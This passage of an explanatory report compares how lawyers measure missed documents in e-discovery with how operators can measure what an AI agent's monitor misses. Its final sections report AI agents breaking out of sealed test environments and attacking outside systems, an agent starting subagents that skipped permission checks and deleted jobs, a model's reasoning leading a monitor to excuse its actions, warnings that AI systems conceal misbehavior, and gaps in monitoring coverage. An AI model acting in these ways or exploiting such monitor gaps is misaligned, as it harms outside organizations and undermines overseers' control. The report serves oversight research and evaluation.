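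An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The law requires even less of the wholesaler's suppliers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. And because these reporting duties fall on developers, a company that only uses someone else's model has nothing to publish.

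The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models also focuses on developers. Much of the documentation it calls for goes to regulators or to companies that build products on the model, not to the public.

### Whether there is a record to disclose

An operator can only disclose logs that it has kept. Staufer and colleagues found that only ten of the 30 agents provided detailed records of their actions along with visible reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a warning when a customer reached a usage limit.

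On December 3, 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche gave companies a reason to keep better records. He sent Justice Department prosecutors a nine-page memo on how to judge a company's compliance program, its internal system for preventing and detecting crime, when the company develops or uses AI. Although the administration now calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Robinson (2026) points out in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct* that the memo's definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools. It would almost certainly cover the wholesaler's agent.

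Blanche tells prosecutors to examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided, warned about and did, and of what the AI did. One of his sample questions is whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies. At the wholesaler, an auditor who had never worked with the agent should be able to trace the $4,200 payment back through the invoice, the order and the altered supplier record to the fraudster's email. If the log entry is only "supplier record updated", the auditor can't trace the change to the email.

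He also singles out zero data retention, an arrangement in which the AI provider doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's outputs. Prosecutors should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence.

The memo doesn't require companies to keep logs or prescribe any method of record-keeping. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes it as saying that it "creates no new legal obligations". Companies still have an incentive to keep records, because prosecutors may give credit for a serious compliance program even if it failed to prevent a crime, and early detection counts strongly in the company's favor. A company without records would struggle to show either. It also can't rely on having configured the agent properly, because the memo states that "technical permissions and instructions to 'follow the law'"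 don't establish that a program works.

But all this matters only once prosecutors are investigating. They would see the wholesaler's records, but the memo doesn't help a supplier who suspects an underpayment. In the Department of Justice's (2026) announcement, Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs its AI task force, went a little further and urged companies to "welcome independent testing".

The memo also seems to be in tension with the promise of deletion in the *Airbnb v. Tillman* protective order. Tillman said he could erase the folder on his own computer but "cannot independently certify" what happened in the provider's storage and backups. That promise would have been easier to give if the provider had stored nothing, but Blanche wants prosecutors to question that arrangement.

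An operator can satisfy both demands by keeping the complete log itself and having the provider keep nothing. The operator then controls both the evidence and its deletion. This works only if the operator's log captures the full prompts and outputs. Many products may not allow that, so the wholesaler should check before buying one.

### Privacy, trade secrets and security

OpenAI argued that handing over 20 million conversations would invade its users' privacy. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Wang thought three safeguards addressed that concern. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the plaintiffs could do with what remained.

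A sample of 300 cases exposes far fewer people, so the wholesaler's privacy objection is weaker than OpenAI's was. Removing names may not hide its suppliers, though. If only one of them sells 40 tons of flour a month, a purchase order for that amount identifies it. Confidentiality therefore has to depend mainly on the protective order. Outside a lawsuit, the wholesaler would need a contract with real penalties instead.

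That contract should say whether the reader may use AI on the logs, which an evaluator with 300 long cases will want to do. *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point* (Smith, 2026) explains that the court in *Morgan v. V2X* allowed parties to put confidential files into an AI tool only if the provider's contract barred the provider from training on them. After *Tillman*, the contract should also refer to giving a tool "access" to the logs, since a reader might otherwise insist that nothing was uploaded.

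Some critics think the real privacy problem is keeping the logs at all. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said of OpenAI that "if they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data". That is a fair criticism of chat services, which hold details of people's medical and marital troubles. An agent that spends money is different, because deleting its logs early would also destroy the suppliers' evidence. The wholesaler could keep the logs until its suppliers have had time to close their annual accounts and notice a shortfall, and then delete whatever nobody has disputed.

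A company can reasonably object to publishing an agent's instructions if they contain trade secrets a competitor could copy, but that doesn't justify hiding them from everyone. The wholesaler could show them under strict limits on use, as the mining companies in *Rio Tinto* did with their irrelevant business papers. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but the developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the original text for five years. Someone with the power to demand the original can later check whether the developer's justification was honest.

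The security objection is the hardest to answer. A protective order can punish a supplier's employee who leaks the monitor's instructions, but by then fraudsters may know how to avoid being flagged. Suppliers don't need to read the instructions, though. Federal judges can appoint an expert who works for neither side, and the wholesaler and its main suppliers could hire one together. The expert would read the instructions, test the monitor with forged invoices, and tell the suppliers which kinds of harm the monitor looks for and how many forgeries it missed, without revealing its rules. The suppliers should have a say in choosing the expert and pay part of the fee, because if the wholesaler alone chose and paid the expert, they would again be relying on its word.

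## Measuring how much a document review missed

An expert who plants forgeries to test a monitor can count how many it missed. Lawyers have to use a random sample to estimate how many responsive documents a search missed, because nobody knows how many the collection contains. The figures they exchange are easy to misread.

### What a sample of 2,400 can measure

Review protocols often require a sample with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. MSL's sample of 2,399 emails in *Da Silva Moore* met that standard. Peck approved it again in *Rio Tinto*, where it required sampling 2,395 documents from a collection of a million. The parties in *James v. Cerebras* chose the same standard for sampling the documents their AI excludes.

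MSL's sample size is based on how much random samples vary. If a share p of a large collection is responsive and the team draws n documents at random, the share in the sample has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of samples, the share falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p. Setting 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) equal to 0.02, a margin of two percentage points, and solving for n gives the formula for the sample size. The result is largest when p is 0.5, at 2,401 documents.

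The two-point margin applies to richness but not to recall, because only the responsive documents in the sample help to estimate recall, and there may be very few of them. In each row below, the team draws 2,400 documents and the review found three-quarters of the responsive ones.

| Richness | Responsive documents in the sample | Found by the review | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
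| 50% | 1,200 | 900 | 75% | 72% to 77% |
| 5% | 120 | 90 | 75% | 67% to 82% |
| 1% | 24 | 18 | 75% | 55% to 88% |

When only 1% of the documents in a collection are responsive, a lawyer who reports 75% recall "with a 2% margin of error" can't rule out that the review missed more than 40% of the responsive documents.

Many lawyers also know the figure of 385 documents, which gives a margin of five points. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that estimating recall to that margin takes 385 responsive documents. At 1% richness, a team would have to read about 38,500 randomly chosen documents to find that many. Three of the five co-authors work for Relativity, which sells the aiR review tool, but the arithmetic is right. The paper's own advice is less strict. It suggests samples of 1,000 to 3,000 documents "or more" when richness is below 10%,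 although even at 10% a team would need 3,850 to find 385 responsive ones.

Sampling only the null set doesn't solve the problem. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them responsive. The software flags 8,500, and the team reads 1,500 of the remaining 491,500 and finds ten that are responsive. That implies about 3,290 missed documents and a recall of 67%, but ten documents are too few for a precise estimate, so the interval runs from 41% to 83%. Even that interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the total of 10,000 were exact, when that total is an estimate from an earlier sample.

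### Why a low elusion rate isn't enough

The Cerebras parties also agreed to expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%, according to eDiscovery Today. That means at least 97 of every 100 excluded documents are irrelevant. Ahmadia and colleagues warn against reading it as 97% recall.

The table shows three searches, each of a different collection of a million documents. In every search, 80% of the flagged documents are responsive and the elusion rate is exactly 3%.

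| Documents flagged | Responsive documents found | Responsive documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 400,000 | 15,000 | 96% |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 27,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 29,700 | 21% |

All three searches meet the limit, including the one that missed almost four-fifths of the responsive documents. A fixed elusion limit is therefore strictest when responsive documents are common and most lenient when they are rare, which is also when a search is most likely to miss them.

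The parties could instead agree on a recall target and work out the elusion limit from it. A search that found 8,000 responsive documents can miss at most 2,667 and still have 75% recall. In a null set of 990,000 documents, that is an elusion rate of 0.27%, a limit 11 times stricter than 3%. But the parties can't calculate this limit until they know how many responsive documents the search found, whereas they can write 3% into a protocol on the first day.

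### Documents that keywords removed

A low rate seems to have misled Judge Miller in the Biomet hip-implant litigation. Biomet had collected 19.5 million documents, used keywords to cut them to 3.9 million, and removed duplicates to leave 2.5 million before applying predictive coding. The plaintiffs wanted Biomet to go back and apply it to all 19.5 million. Miller refused in the *Order Regarding Discovery of ESI*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana in April 2013. He wrote that Biomet's sampling suggested that "a comparatively modest number of documents would be found".

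Biomet had estimated, with 99% confidence, that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the documents without a keyword were responsive. For the original collection, the range was 1.37% to 2.47%. Both ranges apply to millions of documents. At their midpoints, the keywords missed about 147,000 of roughly 374,000 responsive documents, so their recall, the share of responsive documents they found, was about 61%. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) also puts the recall at approximately 60%.

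Other critics gave more alarming figures. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) calculated that the keywords might have excluded more responsive documents than they retrieved. Backstop LLP's *Federal court approves pre-predictive coding keyword filtration based on faulty math* (2013), a blog post by a company that sells predictive coding, put keyword recall between 22% and 82%. Backstop got the 22% by combining the lowest plausible total with the highest plausible number of misses. Both are unlikely to be true at once, so 60% is a better guide than 52%, the midpoint of Backstop's range.

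Biomet's predictive coding could find only documents that the keyword search had kept. If the search kept 60% of the relevant documents and predictive coding found 80% of those, recall over the whole collection was 60% × 80%, or 48%.

Each further stage lowers total recall. Grossman and Cormack give an example in which keywords, TAR and human reviewers each have a recall of 70%. Together, the three stages find 70% × 70% × 70%, or 34%, of the responsive documents. If each stage has a recall of 85%, the total is 61%, and dropping the keywords raises it to 72%. Grossman and Cormack advise against using keywords before TAR, but recommend very broad ones if a party must use them, for instance because of storage costs. The software can easily discard the extra irrelevant documents.

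Miller may still have reached a defensible result. Biomet had already spent about $1.07 million on e-discovery and, according to Backstop, estimated that processing the documents without keywords would add another $2 million in vendor charges. That is about $14 for each missed document, before any lawyer read it. A judge could reasonably consider that too much, or consider it cheap in litigation with hundreds of plaintiffs, but Miller needed to weigh the cost against the roughly 147,000 missed documents. The plaintiffs didn't help him, because they relied on the 1985 rail-accident study and similar research when they could have made a stronger case with Biomet's own numbers.

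### The Broiler Chicken protocol

Five years later, a court in Chicago adopted a check that covers more of the review. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, buyers accused the largest US poultry producers of limiting the supply of chicken to keep prices high. According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost*, the case had nearly 30 defendants, and the magistrate judge, Jeffrey Gilbert, expected trouble over searches. He appointed a specialist, Maura Grossman, as special master to settle technical disputes for the court. The protocol they both signed is in Gilbert (2018), *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*.

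The check applies whether or not a party used TAR, so it is consistent with Peck's rule against a higher standard for TAR. Once a party thinks it has found substantially all the responsive documents, it sorts its documents into three piles: those it identified as responsive, those a person read and rejected, and those TAR excluded without anyone reading them. It randomly draws 500 documents from the responsive pile, 500 from the rejected pile and 2,000 from the unread pile. A party that had people read every document has no unread pile, so it draws 2,500 from the rejected pile.

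The party then mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of where each came from or how it was labeled. A lawyer who knows the case labels them all again. If the lawyer could see that a document came from the unread pile, they would know that calling it responsive would lower the party's recall.

In an invented example, a party has a million documents, and the blind review produces these results:

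| Pile | Documents | Sample | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as responsive | 50,000 | 500 | 450 | 45,000 |
| Read and rejected | 100,000 | 500 | 30 | 6,000 |
| Excluded by TAR, unread | 850,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 8,500 |

The estimate for each pile is its size multiplied by the share of its sample that was responsive. Recall is the 45,000 responsive documents found divided by the 59,500 that exist, or 76%. If the party had trusted its reviewers' labels and sampled only the unread pile, it would have counted 50,000 found and 8,500 missed, and reported recall of 85%. Sampling the rejected pile reveals reviewers' mistakes that an ordinary elusion test can't detect.

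Most of the uncertainty comes from the sample of the unread pile, where each responsive document represents 425 in the collection. If the lawyer had found 30 responsive documents in that sample instead of 20, estimated recall would have dropped to 71%. The 95% interval for the 76% recall estimate is roughly 70% to 81%.

An appendix to Gilbert's order describes a recall of about 70% to 80% as "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of," an adequate review. A review can be adequate below that range or inadequate above it, depending on what it missed. The party therefore has to give the other side any responsive, non-privileged documents in the sample that it hadn't already produced, along with a list of all 3,000 sampled documents and their labels. If the rejected or unread piles still hold a substantial number of important, non-duplicate documents, the party continues the review and repeats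 the check. Grossman would decide if the parties couldn't agree.

The protocol has two gaps. The lawyer who does the blind review works for the producing party and may have taken part in the original review. If that lawyer reads a request too narrowly, as the FTC suspected Uber's reviewers of doing, the blind review will repeat the mistake. The other side can't catch the mistake because it doesn't receive copies of the sampled documents that the lawyer calls non-responsive.

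Counting under the protocol also starts only after keywords and other filters have reduced the collection, on the assumption that what remains is complete. Gilbert dealt with keywords separately, by letting the requesting party propose a limited number of people whose email would go to TAR without a keyword filter, and suggest more search terms once, after the first documents arrived. These steps might have improved the search, but they wouldn't have measured how much the keywords missed. The companies in *Rio Tinto* did have to sample the documents their keywords removed.

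Ahmadia and colleagues would add a second look after the blind review. Where the reviewer's label differs from the original, the reviewer would see the original and could change their own. This would correct some of the reviewer's mistakes, but a lawyer for the producing party has a reason to make mostly the changes that raise measured recall. In the example above, changing five of the 20 responsive documents in the unread sample to "non-responsive" would raise recall from 76% to 78%. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend keeping a log of every change. The requesting party should ask for that log and for the documents in it.

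### Testing until the review passes

A party that fails a check will usually read more documents and test again. If it stops as soon as it passes, it may be stopping on a lucky sample. Suppose 1% of the null set is responsive, and the party passes if a random sample of 300 contains no responsive documents. It has only a 5% chance of passing one test. If it runs ten tests with fresh samples and the null set doesn't improve in between, its chance of passing at least once is about 40%. In a real review the null set does improve between tests, but a lucky sample can still end the review too early.

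Continuous active learning (CAL) makes it easy to stop a review too early by accident, because a team can estimate recall after every batch. Teams commonly label a random sample before the review starts, then stop as soon as they have found, say, 80% of the responsive documents in that sample. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) proves that this method is biased. In a simplified case with a target of 50% and ten responsive documents in the sample, the review stops at a true recall of about 45% on average. With 100 responsive documents, the bias nearly disappears and the average is 49.5%, but slightly more than half of all reviews would still stop short of the target.

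Lewis and colleagues fix this by deciding in advance how many of the sampled documents the review must find, and setting that number above the target. To be 95% confident of 80% recall, a team needs:

| Responsive documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

The first row is simple to check. If true recall were only 80%, the chance that the review had found all 14 documents would be 0.8 to the power of 14, or 4.4%. With 13 documents it would be 5.5%, which is above the 5% limit for 95% confidence. The team can look at its progress as often as it likes because doing so doesn't change the number of documents required.

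A small sample takes less work to collect but can make the review far more expensive. A team whose sample contains 14 responsive documents can't stop until the review has found all of them, and the software may have ranked one near the bottom. In one category of the test collection that Lewis and colleagues used, the most expensive of 100 trials with 14 documents cost 14 times as much as the most expensive with 30. But when only 1% of documents are responsive, a team has to read about 3,000 random documents to find 30 responsive ones, and nearly 46,000 to find 457. The best sample size depends on how rare responsive documents are and how well the software ranks them.

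Grossman and Cormack had earlier proposed a similar rule: set aside ten responsive documents and stop the review after finding all of them. They promised 70% recall with 95% confidence, and Lewis and colleagues confirm that the rule achieves this, with recall of about 74% at that confidence level. But if someone has wrongly labeled one of the ten as responsive, the team could end up reading almost everything in search of it.

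Another common method, the "countdown", fails more seriously. The team first estimates how many responsive documents exist, then reviews documents until it has found 80% of that number. Suppose a million documents include 10,000 responsive ones. A sample of 2,400 should contain 24 of them, but could easily contain 31 or 17. With 31, the team would estimate a total of about 13,000 and aim to find 10,400, which is more than exist, so it would read the whole collection. With 17, it would estimate about 7,100 and stop at 5,700, with a true recall of 57%.

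Stopping rules without a guarantee can still be useful. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* describes one that estimates how many relevant documents remain by modeling the review's progress. In tests, one version had the smallest average squared error in recall of the rules compared. The rule is therefore a sensible way to decide when to run a proper check, but an opponent can't tell from a good average whether a particular review fell short.

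Lewis and colleagues also explain why an opponent should care who chooses the stopping point. A company that would prefer to hand over nothing, but has to hand over 80%, doesn't want its software to find 90%, so it has every reason to accept the first passing result.

### When a few documents matter most

Recall counts every responsive document equally. In a price-fixing case with 1,000 responsive documents, 900 might be routine price lists and 100 might be emails between executives. A search that found every price list but none of the emails would have 90% recall. A plaintiff would prefer a search that found every email and 60% of the price lists, even though its recall would be only 64%.

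The parties can partly solve this by measuring recall separately for the executives' email and, as Gilbert required, examining what the missed documents contain. Neither step will reliably reveal a single decisive document, because a sample of 2,000 from a null set of 850,000 has only about a one in 425 chance of including it.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) shows that this limit applies to any method of checking. It first proves that reading the documents a search found can't reveal how many it missed. Two collections could match on every document found, while one had no responsive documents in its null set and the other had only responsive documents there. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study made the mistake of judging their searches by the relevant documents they had found.

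They then work out how much of the null set someone has to read. To be 95% confident that fewer than m responsive documents remain among N excluded ones, it is enough to read about 3N/m of them at random and find none responsive. When m is very small, the exact number is somewhat lower. For the 850,000 unread documents in the worked example:

| To show that the search missed fewer than | Documents to read, with none responsive |
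|---|---|
| 8,500 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 220,000 |
| 1 | 807,500 |

No valid procedure can do much better. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any such procedure must read a number of documents proportional to N/m, even if it chooses each document based on the ones it has already read. To show that there are fewer than ten misses, a procedure that usually succeeds when nothing is missing would have to read about 76,500 documents on average. So a party can't rely on a sample to promise that it has found every important document.

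The proof has to allow for missed documents anywhere in the null set. In practice, they may cluster just below the software's cut-off or in one employee's files, and a lawyer who looks there first may find them quickly. But if the lawyer finds nothing, any conclusion about what the review missed depends on the lawyer having guessed the right place to look.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate a lower bound on recall from cautious estimates of how many documents were found and how many were missed. Extending their method to the three piles in the worked example gives 95% confidence that recall was at least about 66%. This bound is lower than the 76% estimate, but it is the figure to use when judging whether the review met a minimum.

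They also require a team that has used a sample to improve its search to certify the improved search on newly labeled documents. A team that plans ten tests from the start can make each one stricter. To show that less than 1% of the null set is responsive, each test would then need 528 documents with none responsive, compared with 299 for a single test.

Their guarantees assume that every label in the sample is correct, but competent lawyers often disagree about how to label a document. If the reviewer overlooks a fifth of the responsive documents in the null-set sample, the estimate of missed documents will be a fifth too low, and a bigger sample won't correct the error.

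### Where the 70% to 80% target came from

The federal rules don't mention recall, and a major patent lawsuit may justify a higher target than a routine employment dispute. Lawyers often treat a review as complete once recall reaches 75% or 80%, which Ahmadia and colleagues call a misconception. Judge Hixson left the question open in *FTC v. Uber*.

The lawyers in Blair and Maron's 1985 experiment wanted 75% recall. That figure entered the courts through *Global Aerospace*, the aircraft-hangar case. Landow Aviation's *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order*, filed before the judge's April 2012 ruling, gives the average recall in early studies as 59.3% for human review, 20% for keywords and 76.7% for predictive coding. Landow therefore promised about 75%, although the predictive coding figure came from two teams hand-picked by Grossman and Cormack. The target began as a prediction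 of what good software could achieve, and nobody had asked how much the other side needed to see.

Verga's *Reported Results in Global Aerospace, Technology-Assisted Review Series Part 4* identifies *Global Aerospace* as the first case to report results from technology-assisted review on the record. Landow's lawyers trained the software on 5,000 documents, and it missed about 31,000 relevant ones, according to eDiscovery Daily's *Is 31,000 Missed Relevant Documents an Acceptable Outcome?* Landow produced about 173,000 documents, so even if all of them were relevant, recall (the share of relevant documents found) was at most 85%. The elusion rate (the share of discarded documents that were relevant) was about 2.8%, which would have satisfied the parties in *Cerebras*.

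A year later, the Biomet plaintiffs told Judge Miller that predictive coding finds 75% to 95% of relevant documents. Miller looked for the source of these figures and could find none for the 95%. The 75% seemed to come from a *New York Law Journal* article that had only reported what one defendant, Landow, proposed, but by then the figure was circulating as if it were a research finding.

Grossman and Cormack's 2020 chapter better supports the 70% to 80% range. They expect a competent reviewer to identify at most about 70% of the documents that another qualified person would call responsive. A full human review would then score at most about 70% in a blind check like Gilbert's, and a TAR process that scores 70% to 80% would do at least as well. This puts a number on Peck's comparison with human review. The argument justifies the range only for a recall figure that covers the whole process,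 including the reviewers' mistakes and the documents that keywords removed.

The effort of reviewing more documents is a weaker argument for a fixed recall target. Lewis and colleagues note that relevant documents become rarer as a review proceeds, so each additional point of recall requires more reading. That is a reason to stop at some point, but the right point varies widely. In one of their test categories, the software found every relevant document within the first 6,400 of about 161,000 documents. Stopping at 80% recall in that category would have saved very little work and missed a fifth of the relevant documents.

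A target also means little unless the parties agree on how to measure recall. The party in the worked example could report 85% by trusting its reviewers and sampling only the unread pile, or 76% by following Gilbert's protocol. If keywords had already removed 40% of the responsive documents, roughly as they did at Biomet, the party's recall across all the documents it collected would be 45%.

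## Measuring how much an agent's monitor missed

A random sample of 2,400 documents gives lawyers a rough estimate of recall even when only 1% of the collection is responsive. Operators only tolerate an agent if far fewer than 1% of its actions are harmful, so a sample of 2,400 actions usually contains no harmful ones.

### One harmful action in 10,000

Suppose the wholesaler's agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90 of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

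| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags are right, although the monitor wrongly flags just one harmless action in 1,000. If the agent makes 5,000 payments a day and each takes five actions, it takes 40 days to reach a million actions. The accounts manager would get about 27 flags a day, about two of them real, which is tedious but manageable.

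The misses are harder to estimate. A random sample of 2,400 unflagged actions would contain 0.02 misses on average, so it would almost certainly contain none. From a sample with no misses, the wholesaler could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1,250 misses remain, so recall could be anywhere above about 7%. If the monitor had missed 90 harmful actions instead of ten, its recall would be 50%, and the sample would still contain no misses four times out of five.

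To have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the ten misses, a reviewer would have to read about 259,000 unflagged actions, which would take about two years of full-time work at a minute each. A reviewer could show that recall is at least 75% by reading about 92,000 unflagged actions and finding none harmful. But this monitor, whose true recall is 90%, would fail that test 62% of the time because the reviewer would find at least one of its ten misses.

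A limit on the elusion rate is even less useful for monitoring agents than for document review, because a monitor that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of only 0.01%.

AI developers have people read very little of what their agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that the monitors at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of agent sessions) a week, or one to two in every thousand. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts each week. At that pace, reading 259,000 transcripts would take a century, so a developer needs another way to estimate how much its monitors miss.

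### Planting test incidents

The wholesaler can put known frauds into the agent's work and count how many the monitor flags. For example, it could email the agent forged requests to change suppliers' bank details to accounts the wholesaler controls, so that a missed forgery costs nothing. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 forgeries, the 95% interval for its recall is about 82% to 95%. The width of that interval depends on the number of forgeries, not on how rare real fraud is.

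The method assumes that real frauds are about as hard for the monitor to spot as planted ones. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI previously ran and measured miss rates from under 1% to 23%, depending on how they made the test incidents. A planted case may be too easy to spot because its author left traces, such as wording that no real fraudster would use. Traces can also make a case too hard to spot. The monitor in their study missed some planted attacks because it misclassified them as honest mistakes by the agent.

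If the assumption is wrong, the test may make the monitor look better or worse than it is. A large gap in either direction between its results on planted and real incidents suggests this has happened. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the forgeries but only two of the next six frauds that suppliers report. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the forgeries were probably unrepresentative. The wholesaler can check for this problem sooner by asking several people to write forgeries independently. If the monitor catches 95% of one person's forgeries and 60% of another's, the wholesaler shouldn't report the average as the monitor's recall.

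### Sampling where the risk is highest

A reviewer can also spend more time on the unflagged actions that look most suspicious. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that plain random sampling gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate when defects are rare. It proposes dividing the items into groups by risk score and sampling likely defects more often within each group. Weighting each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects for the uneven sampling.

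Sampling from each group separately can make estimates of recall much more precise. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a test of a language model that classifies text from a central bank's conversations with companies. The researchers drew 60 items from each of ten groups, repeated this 1,000 times and compared the results with plain random sampling. Estimated recall was about 95% with both methods, but the spread of the estimates was 0.014 when sampling by group, compared with 0.034 for plain random sampling.

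In the million-action example, a reviewer might read the 5,000 unflagged actions with the highest scores and a random 2,400 of the other 993,910. If seven of the ten misses are among the 5,000, the reviewer will find all seven. A reviewer who instead read 7,400 unflagged actions chosen at random would find 0.07 misses on average.

But the wholesaler still can't rule out another 1,240 or so misses among the low-scoring actions from a clean sample of 2,400. Although it has learned seven things to fix and has a better estimate of recall, it can still guarantee a recall of only about 7%.

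The extra reading helps only if harmful actions tend to score high. A harmful action in the low-scoring sample is evidence that they don't, so finding one should make the wholesaler distrust the scores. The wholesaler will be tempted to dismiss it as a fluke, because that one action would represent about 414 others and cut estimated recall from 93% to 18%. The wholesaler also shouldn't rely entirely on scores from the monitor it is testing, because a monitor that fails to recognize a kind of fraud may well give it a low score. It can also use facts that don't depend on the monitor's judgment, such as "first payment to a new account".

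### Comparing two monitors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. The wholesaler can do the same with two monitors. Suppose the original monitor catches 90 harmful actions and another monitor catches 80, of which the original also caught 72. The original has then caught 90% of what the other monitor found. If it also caught 90% of all harmful actions, there were 100 in total. The two monitors found 98 between them, so two got past both.

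This estimate works only if the monitors miss things independently. In practice, both will probably catch the obvious frauds and miss the subtle ones, which makes the estimated total too low. If 78 of the 80 overlapped instead of 72, the estimate would be 90 × 80 ÷ 78, or about 92. The two monitors would also have found 92 between them, so the wholesaler would conclude that they had missed nothing when eight harmful actions remained.

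Planted forgeries can show whether the two monitors tend to miss the same ones. If one monitor misses 10% of them and the other misses 20%, and their misses are independent, about 2 in every 100 should get past both. If 8 do, the wholesaler should discard the overlap estimate.

Two searches Anthropic ran in 2026 show how weak overlapping results can be as evidence. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off and gained access to other organizations' systems. In August, it found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had overlooked. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. In September, Anthropic reported that this search had found the same four incidents and no others as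 severe.

Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it designed the larger search, so finding them again shows little about what else the search could find. This weakens the overlap estimate that no incidents remain to be found, which relies on the search having found all three of the original incidents.

Different kinds of evidence are more likely to be independent than the results of two programs reading the same log. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists automated monitoring of its coding agent, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring and reports from outside users. The wholesaler could compare its monitor's flags with its bank's fraud alerts and its suppliers' complaints. A supplier that hasn't been paid will complain even if nothing in the log looks suspicious.

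### Working back from real incidents

When an operator learns of harm from a source other than the monitor, it can check the log to see whether the monitor flagged it. Anthropic did this for three of its four incidents by running its monitors on the old transcripts. Its offline monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted. Auto mode, a separate check that ships with Anthropic's coding product, can block an action before it happens.

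| Incident | Actions the offline monitor flagged | Actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package | About 1% (probably missed) | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company | About 50% (caught) | 55% |
| A research model broke into an outside system | Caught; no percentage given | 7% |

Each tool was weak on an incident that the other would probably have caught. The offline monitor, a language model, treated Mythos 5's actions as permitted because Mythos 5's written reasoning described its targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the same actions. The monitor would have caught the research model, but probably only because that model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it.

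Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch this behavior. That is weaker evidence, since it built them after discovering the incidents.

Three incidents are far too few to estimate recall. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, catching two of three would be consistent with a recall from 9% to 99%.

The cases people find aren't a random sample, because some kinds of harm are easier to notice than others. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, discusses an example. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. The problem becomes visible when an audit or a customer finds a kind of harm that employees had never reported.

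The method also needs a complete log. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, describes an incident that left no monitoring record. An employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this. The testing nonprofit METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, which would make logs even less reliable.

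### What the published figures leave out

According to the blogger's account, Anthropic's monitors read all of the reasoning-enabled output from its common agent software in the months up to July 2026, but only 25% of the consequential tool calls by common coding agents. They read 0.2% of other traffic that showed signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything else. The incidents behind Anthropic's decision to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, even a perfect monitor would catch only one harmful action in 500, though it would be more likely to catch a long incident because it might read any part of it.

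This is the same problem as in Biomet, except that sampling rather than keywords limits what gets reviewed. A monitor that reads 25% of an agent's activity and catches 90% of the misconduct in what it reads has an overall recall of 22.5%. Anthropic wrote in September that its offline monitoring now covers nearly all internal agent use, so its coverage has improved a lot since the summer.

OpenAI says that under 0.1% of its traffic is unmonitored. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cautions that high coverage in one category of activity can hide gaps in another. It cites a pilot assessment in which METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed every call made by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts.

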